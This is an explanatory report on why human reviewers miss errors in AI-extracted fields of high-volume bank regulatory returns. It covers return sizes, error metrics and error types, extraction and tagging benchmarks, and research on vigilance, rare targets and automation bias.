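# Human review of AI outputs in high-volume regulatory reporting: why it fails and what can be done

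## Regulatory returns, AI extraction and the reviewer's task

A regulatory return is a report that a bank, investment firm or other regulated company must file with its supervisor. It consists of fields, each holding a single amount, date, code or classification. The reporting instructions, made up of legal text and guidance, define what belongs in each field. Supervisors use returns to follow a firm's capital, lending and risks between inspections, and they rely on the firm to fill in the fields correctly.

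Many values in a regulatory return come straight from a firm's databases. Others are in documents such as loan agreements, and firms have begun to use AI systems to extract them. A person usually checks the result before the firm files it. There is little direct evidence on how many errors that person misses or what else might catch them. Researchers have run few experiments on people who review returns, and most of what they know about this kind of checking comes from data entry, medical evidence reviews and industrial inspection.

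### How large the returns are

The European Banking Authority (EBA) drafts the common framework under which banks in the European Union report their capital (the COREP templates), their financial statements (FINREP) and other information. The EBA counts about 220 templates and 92,000 defined data points, which are roughly what this report calls fields. No bank has to fill in all of them. A third of the templates apply to every bank, while the rest depend on its size, its activities or set thresholds. Small and non-complex banks are subject to 45,000 of the data points. Returns are monthly, quarterly, half-yearly or annual, depending on the template. The slides for the EBA's industry workshop *Efficient reporting* (2026) give a slightly higher figure, about 95,000 data points for COREP and FINREP.

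National supervisors add their own requests. The EBA found 671 such requests across the European Economic Area in 2025, containing 978,109 data points, though these fell on different banks in different countries. It has proposed cutting the data points in the regular EU framework by 16%, and banks would first report under the new rules for the 30 September 2027 reference date.

The number of values in derivatives reporting, by contrast, grows with the number of trades, because the European Market Infrastructure Regulation (EMIR) requires firms to report each contract by the working day after they conclude, change or end it. Each trade generally has to be reported for both sides, and data repositories compare the two versions. S&P Global (2026) notes that since 27 April 2026 this comparison has covered many more fields. EMIR is also only one of several overlapping regimes. Regulation Tomorrow's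 *ESMA final report on the Call for Evidence on a comprehensive approach* (2026) attributes duplication and rising compliance costs to EU lawmakers having developed each set of transaction-reporting rules largely in isolation from the others.

In the United States, holding companies with $3 billion or more in consolidated assets file the FR Y-9C, a set of consolidated financial statements, every quarter. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supporting Statement for the Financial Statements for Holding Companies* (2026), 352 companies file it, and each return takes an average of 36 to 51 hours, depending on the type of company. They have 40 calendar days after the end of the quarter to file, or 45 at year-end. The Call Report, a closely related form that banks themselves file, gives a sense of the FR Y-9C's size. The Bank Policy Institute's *Streamlining the Call Report* (2026) puts the longest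 version of the Call Report at 88 pages with nearly 800 pages of instructions, up from 51 and about 440 in March 2007. The institute is an industry body arguing for a lighter reporting burden, but its page counts are easy to check.

The most time-consuming American returns are the capital and stress-testing reports for holding companies with $100 billion or more in assets. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) estimates that 35 respondents spend 774,828 hours a year on them, or about 22,000 hours each.

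### One value from contract to filing

Suppose a bank has lent $40 million to a company that rents out construction machinery, and the loan belongs in the FR Y-9C return for 31 March.

The AI system first extracts the principal ($40,000,000), the borrower's name, the currency and the dates from the loan agreement. This is extraction in the strict sense, because the system copies values from a source document into fields.

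The bank must next map the amount to a line of the loan schedule, and the contract alone does not settle which one. If the borrower is an ordinary business, the loan goes with commercial and industrial loans. If the borrower counts as a nondepository financial institution, meaning a financial firm that takes no deposits, the loan goes to item 9.a. A commenter asked the Federal Reserve about this kind of borrower (Federal Register, 2025). In a related return, Field 120 of the schedule for individual corporate loans lists "leasing and non-real estate rental" as a type of nondepository financial borrower, yet many rental companies provide no financing. The Federal Reserve also adopted revised definitions for these lines from 31 March 2026 and allowed companies to apply them early, from the December 2025 report, so two banks could correctly have put the same loan on different lines at year-end.

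The next step is calculation. The ledger shows that the borrower has repaid $4 million, so $36 million is outstanding. The reporting software adds this amount to the other loans on the same line, and the line total, say $1.3 billion, is used to calculate other totals in the return.

A reviewer then checks the work and approves or corrects the value. A responsible officer signs and attests the return, which carries legal duties, and the company submits it by 5 p.m. on the due date. The company must keep the signed copy for three years and, under the instructions, the workpapers for the same period.

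Errors are much easier to spot early in this sequence than at the end. If the agreement also mentions a facility limit of $60 million and the AI system extracts that figure by mistake, a reviewer comparing the field with the contract can see the error at once. A reviewer looking at the finished line sees $1.32 billion instead of $1.3 billion, a difference of about 1.5% that ordinary new lending could easily explain. In The Business Times' *Bank CEOs’ AI obsession collides with warning from watchdogs*, Ruta Merkeviciute, head of digital finance at the EBA, says she wants human oversight at numerous points along a chain of AI processes, not only at its end. Her example was credit assessment, but the same reasoning applies to a return.

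### What the reviewer needs to see

To check the $40 million properly, the reviewer needs three things open together: the source, the reporting instructions and the proposed value.

The source consists of the signed agreement with any amendments, preferably open at the passage from which the system took the figure, and the ledger entry for the repayments. Comparing the source with the proposed value tests the extraction but not the mapping, because a loan agreement doesn't contain the regulator's classification of the borrower. To check the mapping, the reviewer needs the instructions for the return in question, in the version that applies on the reporting date. The same loan can belong on different lines in different returns. The Bank Policy Institute gives the example of loans to American states and local governments, which go on line 8 of the Call Report's loan schedule but on line 9.b(2)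 in the FR Y-9C. Instructions also cover how numbers are written. The Federal Reserve's *Instructions for Preparation of Consolidated Financial Statements for Holding Companies* (2026) require a minus sign, not parentheses, for negative entries.

A reviewer who sees only the proposed value can judge whether it looks plausible, but this is a much weaker test than checking it against the source. The reviewer would have no reason to object to a figure of 60,000,000 in the right format for a borrower of the right size.

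If the full check took two minutes a field, one person would need about 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks, to check 10,000 fields, but the firm has less than six weeks to file. A firm with that many fields has to assign several people, check only some of the fields, or accept a quicker look at each.

### How far firms use AI for this work

Surveys from 2025 and 2026 show a good deal of AI in finance, but few cover regulatory returns separately, and some count pilots or expressions of interest together with systems in daily use.

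*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, gives the clearest split between full deployment and earlier stages. Of the financial firms that answered, 14% had fully deployed AI in regulatory compliance, and a further 27% were piloting or developing it. In finance and financial planning, the function that often prepares returns, the shares were 11% and 26%. In software development, the most mature use, they were 42% and 33%. Compliance covers far more than returns, so the 14% may overstate the use of AI on them. The sample may also inflate the figure, since it had 203 fintechs and 149 traditional institutions, and the fintechs were further along with AI. But use on returns could be higher than 14%, because a bank that extracts loan terms for its returns might have recorded this as process automation, where 32% reported full deployment.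 The survey does support the more modest conclusion that some firms use AI in production in the two most relevant functions, and that about twice as many are piloting or developing it.

Surveys that ask broader questions report higher figures. Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells compliance software, asked about AI or machine learning for any purpose and found that 31.8% of institutions had it in production and 29.1% were running pilots. ProSight Financial Association's *AI in Risk Management*, a summary of a 2026 survey of chief risk officers, reports that 54% of respondents had AI in production somewhere in their institution. It lists better report generation among the successful uses but gives no separate figure for regulatory returns. Wolf & Company's *Survey Results* reports that 60% of respondents' institutions were exploring or investing in data and reporting automation, which measures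 interest and gives little indication of how many had systems in use.

Evidence on extracting information from documents is thinner still. The EBA (2025) lists summarising documents and drawing insights from them among banks' relevant uses of general-purpose AI. *Using generative artificial intelligence in corporate narrative reporting* (Chiu, 2025) reviews research in which AI systems sorted and structured raw company data well, but its subject is the prose reports that companies publish. A passable first draft of such a report has some value, whereas a field in a return is either right or wrong. In the Bloomberg article republished by The Business Times, Bhavi Mehta, a partner at the consultancy Bain, described AI as still experimental at most financial firms, which had rolled it out "in very narrow areas". The Bank Policy Institute agrees with the American regulators that preparing a Call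 Report is not fully automated and often takes significant manual effort.

### Four measures of error

Claims about the accuracy of an AI system or the quality of a review are hard to compare unless they refer to the same quantities. Four quantities are enough for most purposes, and an example with invented numbers shows how they are related. Suppose a return has 10,000 AI-extracted fields, of which 100 (1%) are wrong and 9,900 are correct, and a reviewer flags 70 of the wrong fields and 198 of the correct ones.

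| Measure | Definition | Illustrative return |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | Wrong fields before the check, as a share of all fields | 100 / 10,000 = 1% |
| Detection rate | Wrong fields that the check finds, as a share of all wrong fields | 70 / 100 = 70% |
| False-alarm rate | Correct fields that the check flags, as a share of all correct fields | 198 / 9,900 = 2% |
| Residual error rate | Fields still wrong after all checks, as a share of all fields | 30 / 10,000 = 0.3% |

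If the reviewer corrects every error she finds and introduces no new ones, the residual error rate is the original error rate multiplied by one minus the detection rate: 1% × (1 − 0.7) = 0.3%. But when nearly all the fields are correct, even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms. Here, only 70 of the reviewer's 268 flags, about a quarter, point to a real error. If she changes one in ten of the correct values she flagged to a wrong one, she adds about 20 new errors, and the return is submitted with about 50 errors instead of 30.

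The share of correct decisions is an almost useless measure of a reviewer here, because someone who approves all 10,000 fields without reading them is right 99% of the time and has a detection rate of zero.

The measures also give every wrong field the same weight, whether a date is off by one day or a balance is overstated a thousandfold. A firm that cares about the size of its errors has to record it separately.

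### Why high accuracy per field is not enough

At 99.9% accuracy per field, a return of 10,000 fields will contain 10 errors on average. If errors occur independently, the chance that a return contains none is 0.999^10,000, or roughly one in 22,000. For an even chance of an error-free return, accuracy would have to reach about 99.993% per field.

By the same arithmetic, a reviewer checking the illustrative return, with its 100 errors, would need a detection rate of about 99.3% to have an even chance of removing them all. A rate of 90%, which many people would consider careful work, would leave about 10 errors.

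Errors may not be independent, since one misread instruction can make many fields wrong. Suppose the 10,000 fields fall into 100 groups of 100, and each group depends on a single mapping rule with a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The expected number of errors is still 10, but the chance of an error-free return rises from 0.005% to about 90%, while roughly one return in ten has at least 100 wrong fields.

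## How AI-extracted fields go wrong

Reviewers need different checks to catch a wrong amount copied from a loan agreement and a loan placed on the wrong line of a return. The cause of an error also affects how many other fields are likely to contain the same error.

### Seven types of error

The examples in this table use the same loan to a machinery rental company, with $40 million lent and $36 million outstanding.

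| Type of error | Example | What a reviewer needs to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Misread value | The system reads $40,000,000 on a poor scan as $46,000,000 | The passage in the agreement |
| Wrong unit or sign | The return is in thousands of dollars, but the system enters 36,000,000 instead of 36,000 | The passage and the instruction on units |
| Wrong period or entity | The 31 December balance goes into the 31 March return, or a subsidiary's figure goes into the group's return | The date and entity to which the source figure belongs |
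| Omission | The maturity date is on page 112 of the agreement, but the field is blank | The whole agreement |
| Invented value | The loan has no guarantor, but the field contains a plausible company name | The whole agreement, to confirm that nothing supports the name |
| Correct value in the wrong field | The original $40 million goes into the field for the outstanding balance | The passage and the definitions of both fields |
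| Misapplied reporting instruction | The system treats the rental company as a nondepository financial institution | The reporting instructions and the facts about the borrower |

Several of these errors have turned up in compliance work. OpenSanctions' *Here’s everything that goes wrong when AI does text extraction* gives examples from a sanctions database whose operators use large language models (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude) to turn official notices into records. In one record, the model dropped "Jr" from a name. Another record had a placeholder name for a suspect whom the source didn't identify, despite an instruction in the prompt to leave such people out. A third had an invented birth date and birthplace.

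Errors of period, entity and field are a particular risk with XBRL, a format in which companies attach a machine-readable label, or tag, to each reported figure. *FinReporting* (2026) describes a system that takes figures from XBRL filings and has to choose between consolidated and separate accounts, between periods of different lengths, and between a balance on one date and a flow over time. The tags can also be nearly identical. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) includes a tagging task with separate tags for "InterestExpense" and "InterestExpenseDebt", and for a debt's face amount, fair value and carrying amount. If a loan's face amount is $40 million, software can copy that figure correctly and still make an error by reporting it as the carrying amount.

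Companies made errors in XBRL filings well before they had language models. *FinAuditing* (2025) uses 4,545 official data-quality error messages about 372 companies' filings between 2020 and 2024.

### Scattered and systematic errors

An error is scattered if its cause affects only one field, such as a smudge on a scanned page, and systematic if its cause affects every field that meets the same condition. Most of the seven types can be either. For example, a wrong sign may be an isolated error, or the system may reverse the sign of every repayment.

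Averages can hide systematic errors. In *AI-driven evidence synthesis*, Liu, Lai and colleagues (2025) tested Claude-2 on ten medical trials in 2023, so its accuracy is now of historical interest only. The model extracted 94.8% of 1,873 items correctly, but 79 of the 98 errors were in items about numbers of participants. Two items accounted for 38 of these errors: the number of people assessed for the trial and the number excluded before it began. The model got these right 18% and 9% of the time. Liu and colleagues saw the pattern as good news because a person can quickly check a few known trouble spots. But someone has to find the trouble spots first, which in this case took an expert answer for every item.

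Running the same system twice can help to tell scattered errors from systematic ones. An error that changes between runs shows up as a disagreement, but a system that applies a definition wrongly is likely to repeat the mistake each time. Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, ran each extraction three times, several weeks apart. For the results of medical trials, the three runs agreed on only 45% to 66% of values, depending on the model. The models were from 2024, and newer ones may be more consistent.

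### How one misread definition spoils a consistent return

Suppose the bank has 150 loans, totaling $600 million outstanding, to companies that rent out machinery. None of these companies provides financing, so we can assume their loans belong with commercial and industrial loans. The related return described earlier gives "leasing and non-real estate rental" as an example of a nondepository financial borrower. The AI system takes that phrase from the return and applies it to every rental company, so it puts all 150 loans in item 9.a.

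| Line ($ millions) | Correct | As filed |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial and industrial loans | 5,000 | 4,400 |
| Loans to nondepository financial institutions (item 9.a) | 1,300 | 1,900 |
| All other loans | 8,700 | 8,700 |
| Total loans | 15,000 | 15,000 |

The return understates commercial and industrial loans by 12% and overstates item 9.a by 46%, but total loans are correct and agree with both the ledger and the balance sheet. Every loan's principal, currency, dates and borrower name match its agreement. If the bank also files a list of individual loans, the list will add up to the totals in the return because both contain the same mistake. A supervisor tracking banks' exposure to non-bank financial firms would see $600 million of exposure that doesn't exist.

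The misplaced loans all move in the same direction. If the system had misplaced 150 loans at random, some would have moved into item 9.a and others out of it, and the amounts would have partly cancelled out.

The error is also hard to see in a count of wrong fields. Only the two line totals in the return are wrong, so the mistake would count the same as two mistyped dates. A count of wrongly mapped loans would show 150 errors. To know how well its system maps loans, a firm has to check the mapping before it adds the loans up.

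A reviewer who compares 20 of the loans with their agreements without opening the reporting instructions will approve all 20. A comparison with the previous quarter might show a jump in item 9.a, but not if the system made the same mistake that quarter. In early 2026, a jump could also result legitimately from the revised definitions, which took effect on 31 March. Once someone finds the cause, a single change to the mapping rule corrects all 150 loans.

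### Accuracy on contracts and company filings

Few published tests cover regulatory returns. The closest evidence on extraction comes from contracts and company filings, on which researchers tested models available between mid-2025 and May 2026.

Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Good Clauses*, gave six models 24 public contracts and asked each model for 26 fields per contract in a single request. Lawyers had labelled 508 correct answers. The researchers scored each model on precision, the share of the values it returned that were right, and recall, the share of the lawyers' answers that it found. F1 combines the two into one number:

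F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Across all fields, F1 was 0.820 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 0.817 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.779 for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 had the highest recall of the six models, 0.902, but its precision was only 0.686, so almost a third of the values it returned did not match a lawyer's answer. Olava Extract, a model made by the researchers' own company, Onit, and trained on contracts of this kind, had the best F1, 0.842. Its lead of 0.022 is weak evidence that it is better, because the comparison used 24 contracts and one run per model, with no confidence intervals.

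*ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) used documents closer to those in a bank's loan files, including ten credit agreements averaging 137 pages. It tested six models from the second half of 2025 on extracting 13 fields from each agreement. Identifiers had to match exactly, amounts could differ by up to 0.1%, and another AI model judged whether names and free text meant the same thing. GPT-5 got 113 of the 130 fields right (86.9%), Gemini 3 Flash 111, Gemini 3 Pro 110 and GPT-5.2 105. The two Claude models scored zero, but only because Anthropic's service didn't accept PDFs of more than 100 pages.

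The models did far worse on annual and quarterly company reports, for which the form had 369 fields. No model produced a valid output for any of the seven reports. The failure was in the format, so it doesn't show how many values would have been wrong. In 39 of the 42 attempts, the model either returned nothing usable or left stray commas that made the file unreadable. A firm would notice this at once and could divide the form into smaller requests. The AI providers also offer a setting that is supposed to guarantee the format, but with it the share of valid outputs across all documents fell from 51% to 37%.

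When the output was valid, 72.9% of fields were correct. Ferguson and colleagues point out that valid outputs tended to come from the easier documents, so this figure probably overstates the models' accuracy.

*Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (Ahuja, 2026) tested slightly newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on five banking tasks, two of which were to extract the terms of securities offerings. Four AI models rated each output from 0 to 5, and the three leading systems averaged between 4.09 and 4.31. The ratings also cover how useful an output is and how easily a person could verify it, so they can't be converted into an error rate per field.

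### Accuracy on XBRL tags and regulatory text

XBRL tagging is the closest well-studied equivalent to mapping, because it involves choosing the right category for a figure from a long official list. In *FinTagging*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested two steps of tagging separately on data from 142 annual reports. In the first step, models had to find the reported numbers and identify the type of each, such as an amount of money or a percentage. DeepSeek-V3 did best, with an F1 of 0.69. In the second step, models had to choose the correct tag from 17,688. DeepSeek-V3 again did best, with an accuracy of 18.9%, and GPT-4o reached 18.3%.

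Part of the difficulty came from the set-up. A search program first cut the list to 200 candidates, and the correct tag was among them only about a third of the time. But even when Wang and colleagues made sure the candidates included the correct tag, accuracy rose to only 21.4%. Both models date from 2024, and there seems to be no comparable published result for 2026 models on the full list of tags. The figures are a useful warning that a system can be much better at finding a number than at classifying it, but they don't show how well a current system would do.

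Earlier systems trained specially for tagging had trouble telling very similar tags apart. In *XBRLTagRec*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) responded with a method that uses ChatGPT-3.5 to choose between candidate tags. That model was already several years old, so the paper's evidence is less recent than its publication date suggests.

The evidence on regulatory text comes from older models. *Towards Automated Regulatory Compliance Verification in Financial Auditing with Large Language Models* (Berger, Hillebrand and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell if passages from financial reports met particular accounting requirements. GPT-4, a model from 2023, scored an average F1 of 71.7% on 100 requirements from international standards and 59.3% on a sample of 120 from German law. Auditors had marked 82 of the 100 international requirements as not met, so a program that always answered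 "no" would have been right 82% of the time.

Accuracy also depends on the software around the model, so a firm can't assume that its own system will match a published result for the same model. *Herculean* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurately AI agents checked XBRL filings against American accounting rules in 67 cases. The task was checking, not extraction, but the results show how much the surrounding software can matter. Accuracy ranged from 15.9% to 46.8% across systems built on the same model, DeepSeek-V3.2.

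### Medical evidence extraction as a comparison

Medical researchers have tested extraction more thoroughly, because a systematic review requires them to copy data from many published trials into one table. Like a regulatory return, the table has defined fields and a source for each value. But trial reports are much shorter than most credit agreements, and there are no regulator's instructions on where a value belongs.

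*Evaluating the Performance of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Data Extraction Automation*, by Kasireddy, Chow and colleagues, reports the best result. Their system used a model released in February 2025 and extracted 117,889 data points on 106 variables from 20 cancer articles. Measured against human extraction, its precision was 98.2% and its recall 96.6%. The researchers had refined the system on seven other articles from the same reviews and given it a master list of the data they wanted. A firm could do the same for a standard type of loan agreement, but it shouldn't expect the same result on unfamiliar documents.

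A precision of 98.2% still means about 2,100 wrong values, or more than 100 per article. Precision and recall also don't determine the error rate as defined earlier, because they ignore fields that are correctly blank. Suppose that, of 1,000 fields, 600 should contain a value and 400 should be blank. A system fills in 590 fields and gets 580 right, so its precision is 98.3% and its recall 96.7%, almost the same as in the Claude study. If the ten wrong values are all in fields that should have a value, ten more of those fields are blank by mistake, so 20 fields are wrong and the error rate is 2%. If the ten wrong values are all in fields that should be blank, 20 values are missing as well, so 30 fields are wrong and the error rate is 3%.

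The two measures also don't show whether errors are scattered or systematic. In the Claude study, each variable had about 1,100 values on average, so two completely misunderstood variables could account for all the wrong values. Nor do they show how large each error is, or whether the human data used for comparison contains mistakes. Oami and colleagues went back to the original articles and corrected the mistakes they found in their human data.

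Other medical studies found much lower accuracy, especially for results and costs. In *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, Wang-Silvanto, Jajoo and colleagues (2026) used a commercial tool, Nested Knowledge, to extract data on the costs of pancreatic cancer. A person compared each item with an earlier, fully human review. On average, 72.9% of items were correct, 13.4% incorrect, 7.9% missing and 5.3% incomplete. Cost items had the highest error rate of any data type, with 25.4% incorrect overall and more than half incorrect in one article. The developer has since changed the extraction feature, so these results are for an earlier version.

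Oami and colleagues also published in 2026, but they ran their extractions in May and June 2024 with GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Across 36 studies, they scored 82% to 92% of background items, such as study design, as error-free, compared with 28% to 81% of outcomes, such as the number of deaths. Some of the gap is due to the scoring, because a background item could pass with about 80% of its information correct, while an outcome had to have the right numbers.

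Values with no basis in the source were uncommon in both studies. Wang-Silvanto and colleagues found none, and missing or incorrect data made up 91% of errors in the 2024 extractions. A reviewer who looks mainly for such invented values would therefore miss most errors.

Models aren't always weak on outcomes, either. In the Claude 3.7 Sonnet study, outcome data had the highest precision of any category, at 98.7%, and a recall of 96.4%.

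### Which fields fail most, and where newer models are better

Results from the contract test by Lincoln and colleagues can be compared directly across fields and between two generations of Google's Gemini. The table gives F1 for some of the 26 fields.

| Field | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | 0.980 | 0.970 | 0.980 | 0.970 |
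| Governing law | 0.955 | 0.977 | 0.955 | 0.923 |
| Limitations of liability | 0.684 | 0.933 | 0.811 | 0.720 |
| Effective date | 0.884 | 0.791 | 0.818 | 0.864 |
| Date of signing | 0.737 | 0.703 | 0.615 | 0.667 |
| Total contract value | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| Annual contract value | 0.370 | 0.435 | 0.476 | 0.250 |

The models did best on names and governing law, which a contract usually states outright. They did worst on annual value, which may require combining several payments or converting a monthly fee. Similarly, 62% of Claude-2's errors in the 2023 trial data were failures to work out something that the article implied but didn't state. Many amounts in a return also have to be worked out, including the $36 million balance, which appears nowhere in the loan agreement.

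However, the scores for dates and amounts may be too low. The researchers did not convert either to a common format, so "$40 million" and "$40,000,000" could count as different answers unless the model had also cited the same passage as the lawyers. The annual-value scores may also come from only a few contracts, since only a third of the contracts used to develop Olava Extract stated an annual value.

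The newer version of Gemini returned fewer unsupported values than the older one (precision over all fields rose from 0.693 to 0.783) but missed slightly more real ones (recall fell from 0.898 to 0.860). It was much better at finding liability clauses, but not clearly better on dates or amounts, the fields that matter most in a return. The sample had so few contracts that the small differences may be due to chance.

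OpenAI's models show a similar pattern in *ExtractBench*. The newer GPT-5.2 produced valid output for 21 of the 35 documents, compared with 13 for GPT-5. But on credit agreements, where GPT-5's output was always valid, GPT-5.2 got eight fewer fields right.

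## Why reviewers miss errors among many fields

### How much time there is for each field

One person needs about 83 hours to check 10,000 fields at 30 seconds each. Thirty seconds may be enough to compare a loan's principal with the right passage in the agreement. If the reviewer also has to consult the reporting instructions, the two minutes assumed earlier are more realistic, which brings the total to about 333 hours.

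Reviewers get less than the 40 days allowed for the FR Y-9C because they can't check the values until the firm has closed its ledger and run the extraction. Suppose this leaves ten working days, and each reviewer can check values for six hours a day. The table shows the average time available for each of 10,000 fields, and how it changes if the extraction finishes a week late.

| Reviewers | Ten working days left | Five working days left |
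|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 seconds | 11 seconds |
| 2 | 43 seconds | 22 seconds |
| 4 | 86 seconds | 43 seconds |
| 6 | 130 seconds | 65 seconds |

The firm needs six reviewers to give every field two minutes. If the extraction is a week late, those six have only about one minute per field. Not every field needs two minutes. If 2,000 fields need two minutes and the other 8,000 need 30 seconds, the work takes 133 hours, which three reviewers can finish in ten days but not in five.

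*Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* (Gartlehner, 2025) reports that people checking AI extractions in medical research took a median of 84 minutes per published study. The studies had about 148 items each on average, which works out at about 34 seconds an item. Of the six reviews covered, the three with more than 150 items per study work out at under 30 seconds an item, and the other three at more than a minute. The items in the longer tables may have been simpler, but people may also have hurried because there were so many.

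### Long sessions

Vigilance decrement is the fall in detection as a person keeps watching for rare events. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth demonstrated it in the 1940s. His subjects spent two hours watching a pointer move around a dial in equal steps and had to report the occasional double-length step. They began to miss more of these within about half an hour.

A double step lasted only a moment, so a subject whose attention lapsed could not look again. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that medical screening differs from vigilance experiments in this respect, because an image stays in view until the radiologist moves on. A field in a regulatory return also stays in view, so its reviewer can take a break without missing anything.

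A more recent experiment with images that stayed in view found little sign that detection worsened over time. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students search 320 images of circuit boards for scratches, cracked components and soldering faults. The task took about 90 minutes, with a short break after every 80 images. Students who worked alone sped up from about 19 seconds an image to about 11, but they still found 85% of the five defects that the researchers singled out in the last quarter of the session, compared with about 80% of defects overall. The researchers attributed the faster pace to practice.

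Ninety minutes is short compared with two weeks of checking fields, and the students had no other work to do. The experiment makes it less likely that detection drops sharply within an hour or so when people set their own pace, but it was too short to show how detection changes over several days.

### Rare errors

People also miss more errors when errors are rare, even in a short session. When Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues cut the proportion of images containing a target from 50% to 1% in an artificial baggage-screening task, the share of targets that people missed rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when a target appears in at most one image in ten.

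The usual explanation is that people stop searching sooner when they rarely find anything. Someone who has checked images of 50 bags without finding a weapon learns that "no weapon" is nearly always the right answer, and examines less of the next image before giving it. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites eye-tracking studies in which more than a third of the cancers radiologists missed were in areas they had never looked at.

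Training doesn't remove the effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital screening service's normal work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer. Radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers in normal work, a much higher share than in the later session. The comparison is persuasive because the cancers were the same in both settings.

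Nor is it easy to counteract. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slowing people down and having two people search together. Only one helped: they interrupted the normal work with bursts of frequent targets and told people how they had done. It also increased false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, published in January 2026, still describes the effect as stubborn. (Planting known errors in review work, a related idea, comes up later as a way to measure detection.)

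The return in the earlier example has one wrong field in 100, the same proportion as the rarest targets in the baggage experiment. How well that experiment's result applies here probably depends on the type of error. To check a principal of $40 million, the reviewer goes to the cited passage and compares two numbers. There isn't much searching to cut short, though a bored reviewer may skip the check altogether. To check a blank maturity date, however, she has to search the whole credit agreement, which can run to well over 100 pages, to confirm that it contains no date. If the last 50 blanks were all correct, she may well stop before page 112 and miss a date that appears there.

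### Trust in the machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of examining the evidence oneself. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two resulting kinds of error. An error of commission is following wrong advice, as when a reviewer approves the $60 million facility limit as the loan's principal. An error of omission is overlooking a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

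In an early experiment, published by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999, students monitored gauges in a simulated cockpit, some of them with an automated aid. When the aid failed to report an event, the students using it were more likely to miss the event than those who had only the gauges. Many also followed the aid's wrong advice when the gauges contradicted it.

The circuit-board experiment by Cymek and colleagues is closer to the review of AI extractions, because its second group checked boards after a robot had supposedly inspected them. The students saw a real industrial arm photographing boards, but it couldn't detect anything, so the researchers placed its marks themselves. In the first three blocks of 80 images, the marks were right for all 72 defects. In the last block, five of the 24 defects were unmarked. Both groups saw the same images, so the researchers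 could compare how many of those five each group found.

| | Worked alone | Checked after the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Average found of the five unmarked defects | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Detection rate for those defects | 85% | 66% |

Each image was blurred except where the student pointed the mouse, so the researchers could measure how much of it the student uncovered. The two groups uncovered about the same area and spent about the same time on each image. Both groups also said they had worked hard and done well. Cymek and colleagues conclude that the students who followed the robot still searched the images but paid less attention to what they saw. If this also happens with returns, a firm can't tell from its logs whether a reviewer is checking properly, because she may open every source document, spend 40 seconds on each and still miss what was in it.

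The result needs replication. It depends on five defects and 42 students, and the reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test. A two-sided test on the same statistic would give about 0.07.

*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes an experiment in which people checked a document for errors after someone else had done so. The second checker spent less time and missed more errors than people who checked alone, but only when the first checker was highly reliable. In another experiment the paper describes, researchers told some inspectors that the colleague who had gone before them was highly experienced, although that colleague found only 66% of the flaws. These inspectors detected as many flaws as inspectors who hadn't been told about the colleague's experience. People seem to adjust to the accuracy they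 observe more than to the accuracy they hear about. A reviewer who sees that an AI system is right 99 times in 100 would therefore have plenty of reason to check less carefully.

In one set of experiments, pairs of people searched images for rare targets, one person after the other. Second inspectors who could see the first inspector's marks searched for less time than the first inspectors, but they found about as many targets and raised fewer false alarms. The pairs also found more targets than people who worked alone.

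Experts have also missed many errors when checking the output of language models. In *EduPanel* (2026), a system of three AI agents rated videos of teaching, and the researchers planted errors in some of the ratings before experts reviewed them. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. About a quarter of the ratings they saw contained planted errors, so rarity doesn't explain the low detection rate.

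The experts also gave their own ratings and seldom changed them after seeing the AI's. They revised 17% when the AI's rating was correct and 21% when it was a planted error. A person can apparently recognise a bad output and still leave her own answer unchanged. In a return, an error that a reviewer notices but doesn't correct still reaches the supervisor. However, the experts were judging the quality of lessons, and had no contract or ledger to check it against. People would probably do better on amounts and dates.

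### Holding the source, the rule and the value in mind

To check which line a loan belongs on, a reviewer has to remember what the borrower does while she reads the definition of a nondepository financial institution, then compare both with the line the system chose. If the definition depends on a fact she missed, she has to reread the loan agreement. Each step takes up some of the attention she needs for the others.

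In a well-known 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people watch for failures in an automated engine-monitoring system during a flight simulation. People who also had to steer and manage fuel missed many of the failures, far more than people who only had to monitor the system. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a later review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, which found that people are especially likely to skip checking for themselves when their mental workload is high.

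Reading three documents for one decision is somewhat closer to AI-assisted data analysis than to steering a simulated aircraft. Studies of AI-assisted data analysis often measure complexity by the number of variables a person has to consider, with four counted as low, eight as medium and twelve as high. According to *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025), people depend more on the AI as this number grows. None of these experiments asked people to check a value against both a source and a rule, so the size of the effect on mapping is unknown.

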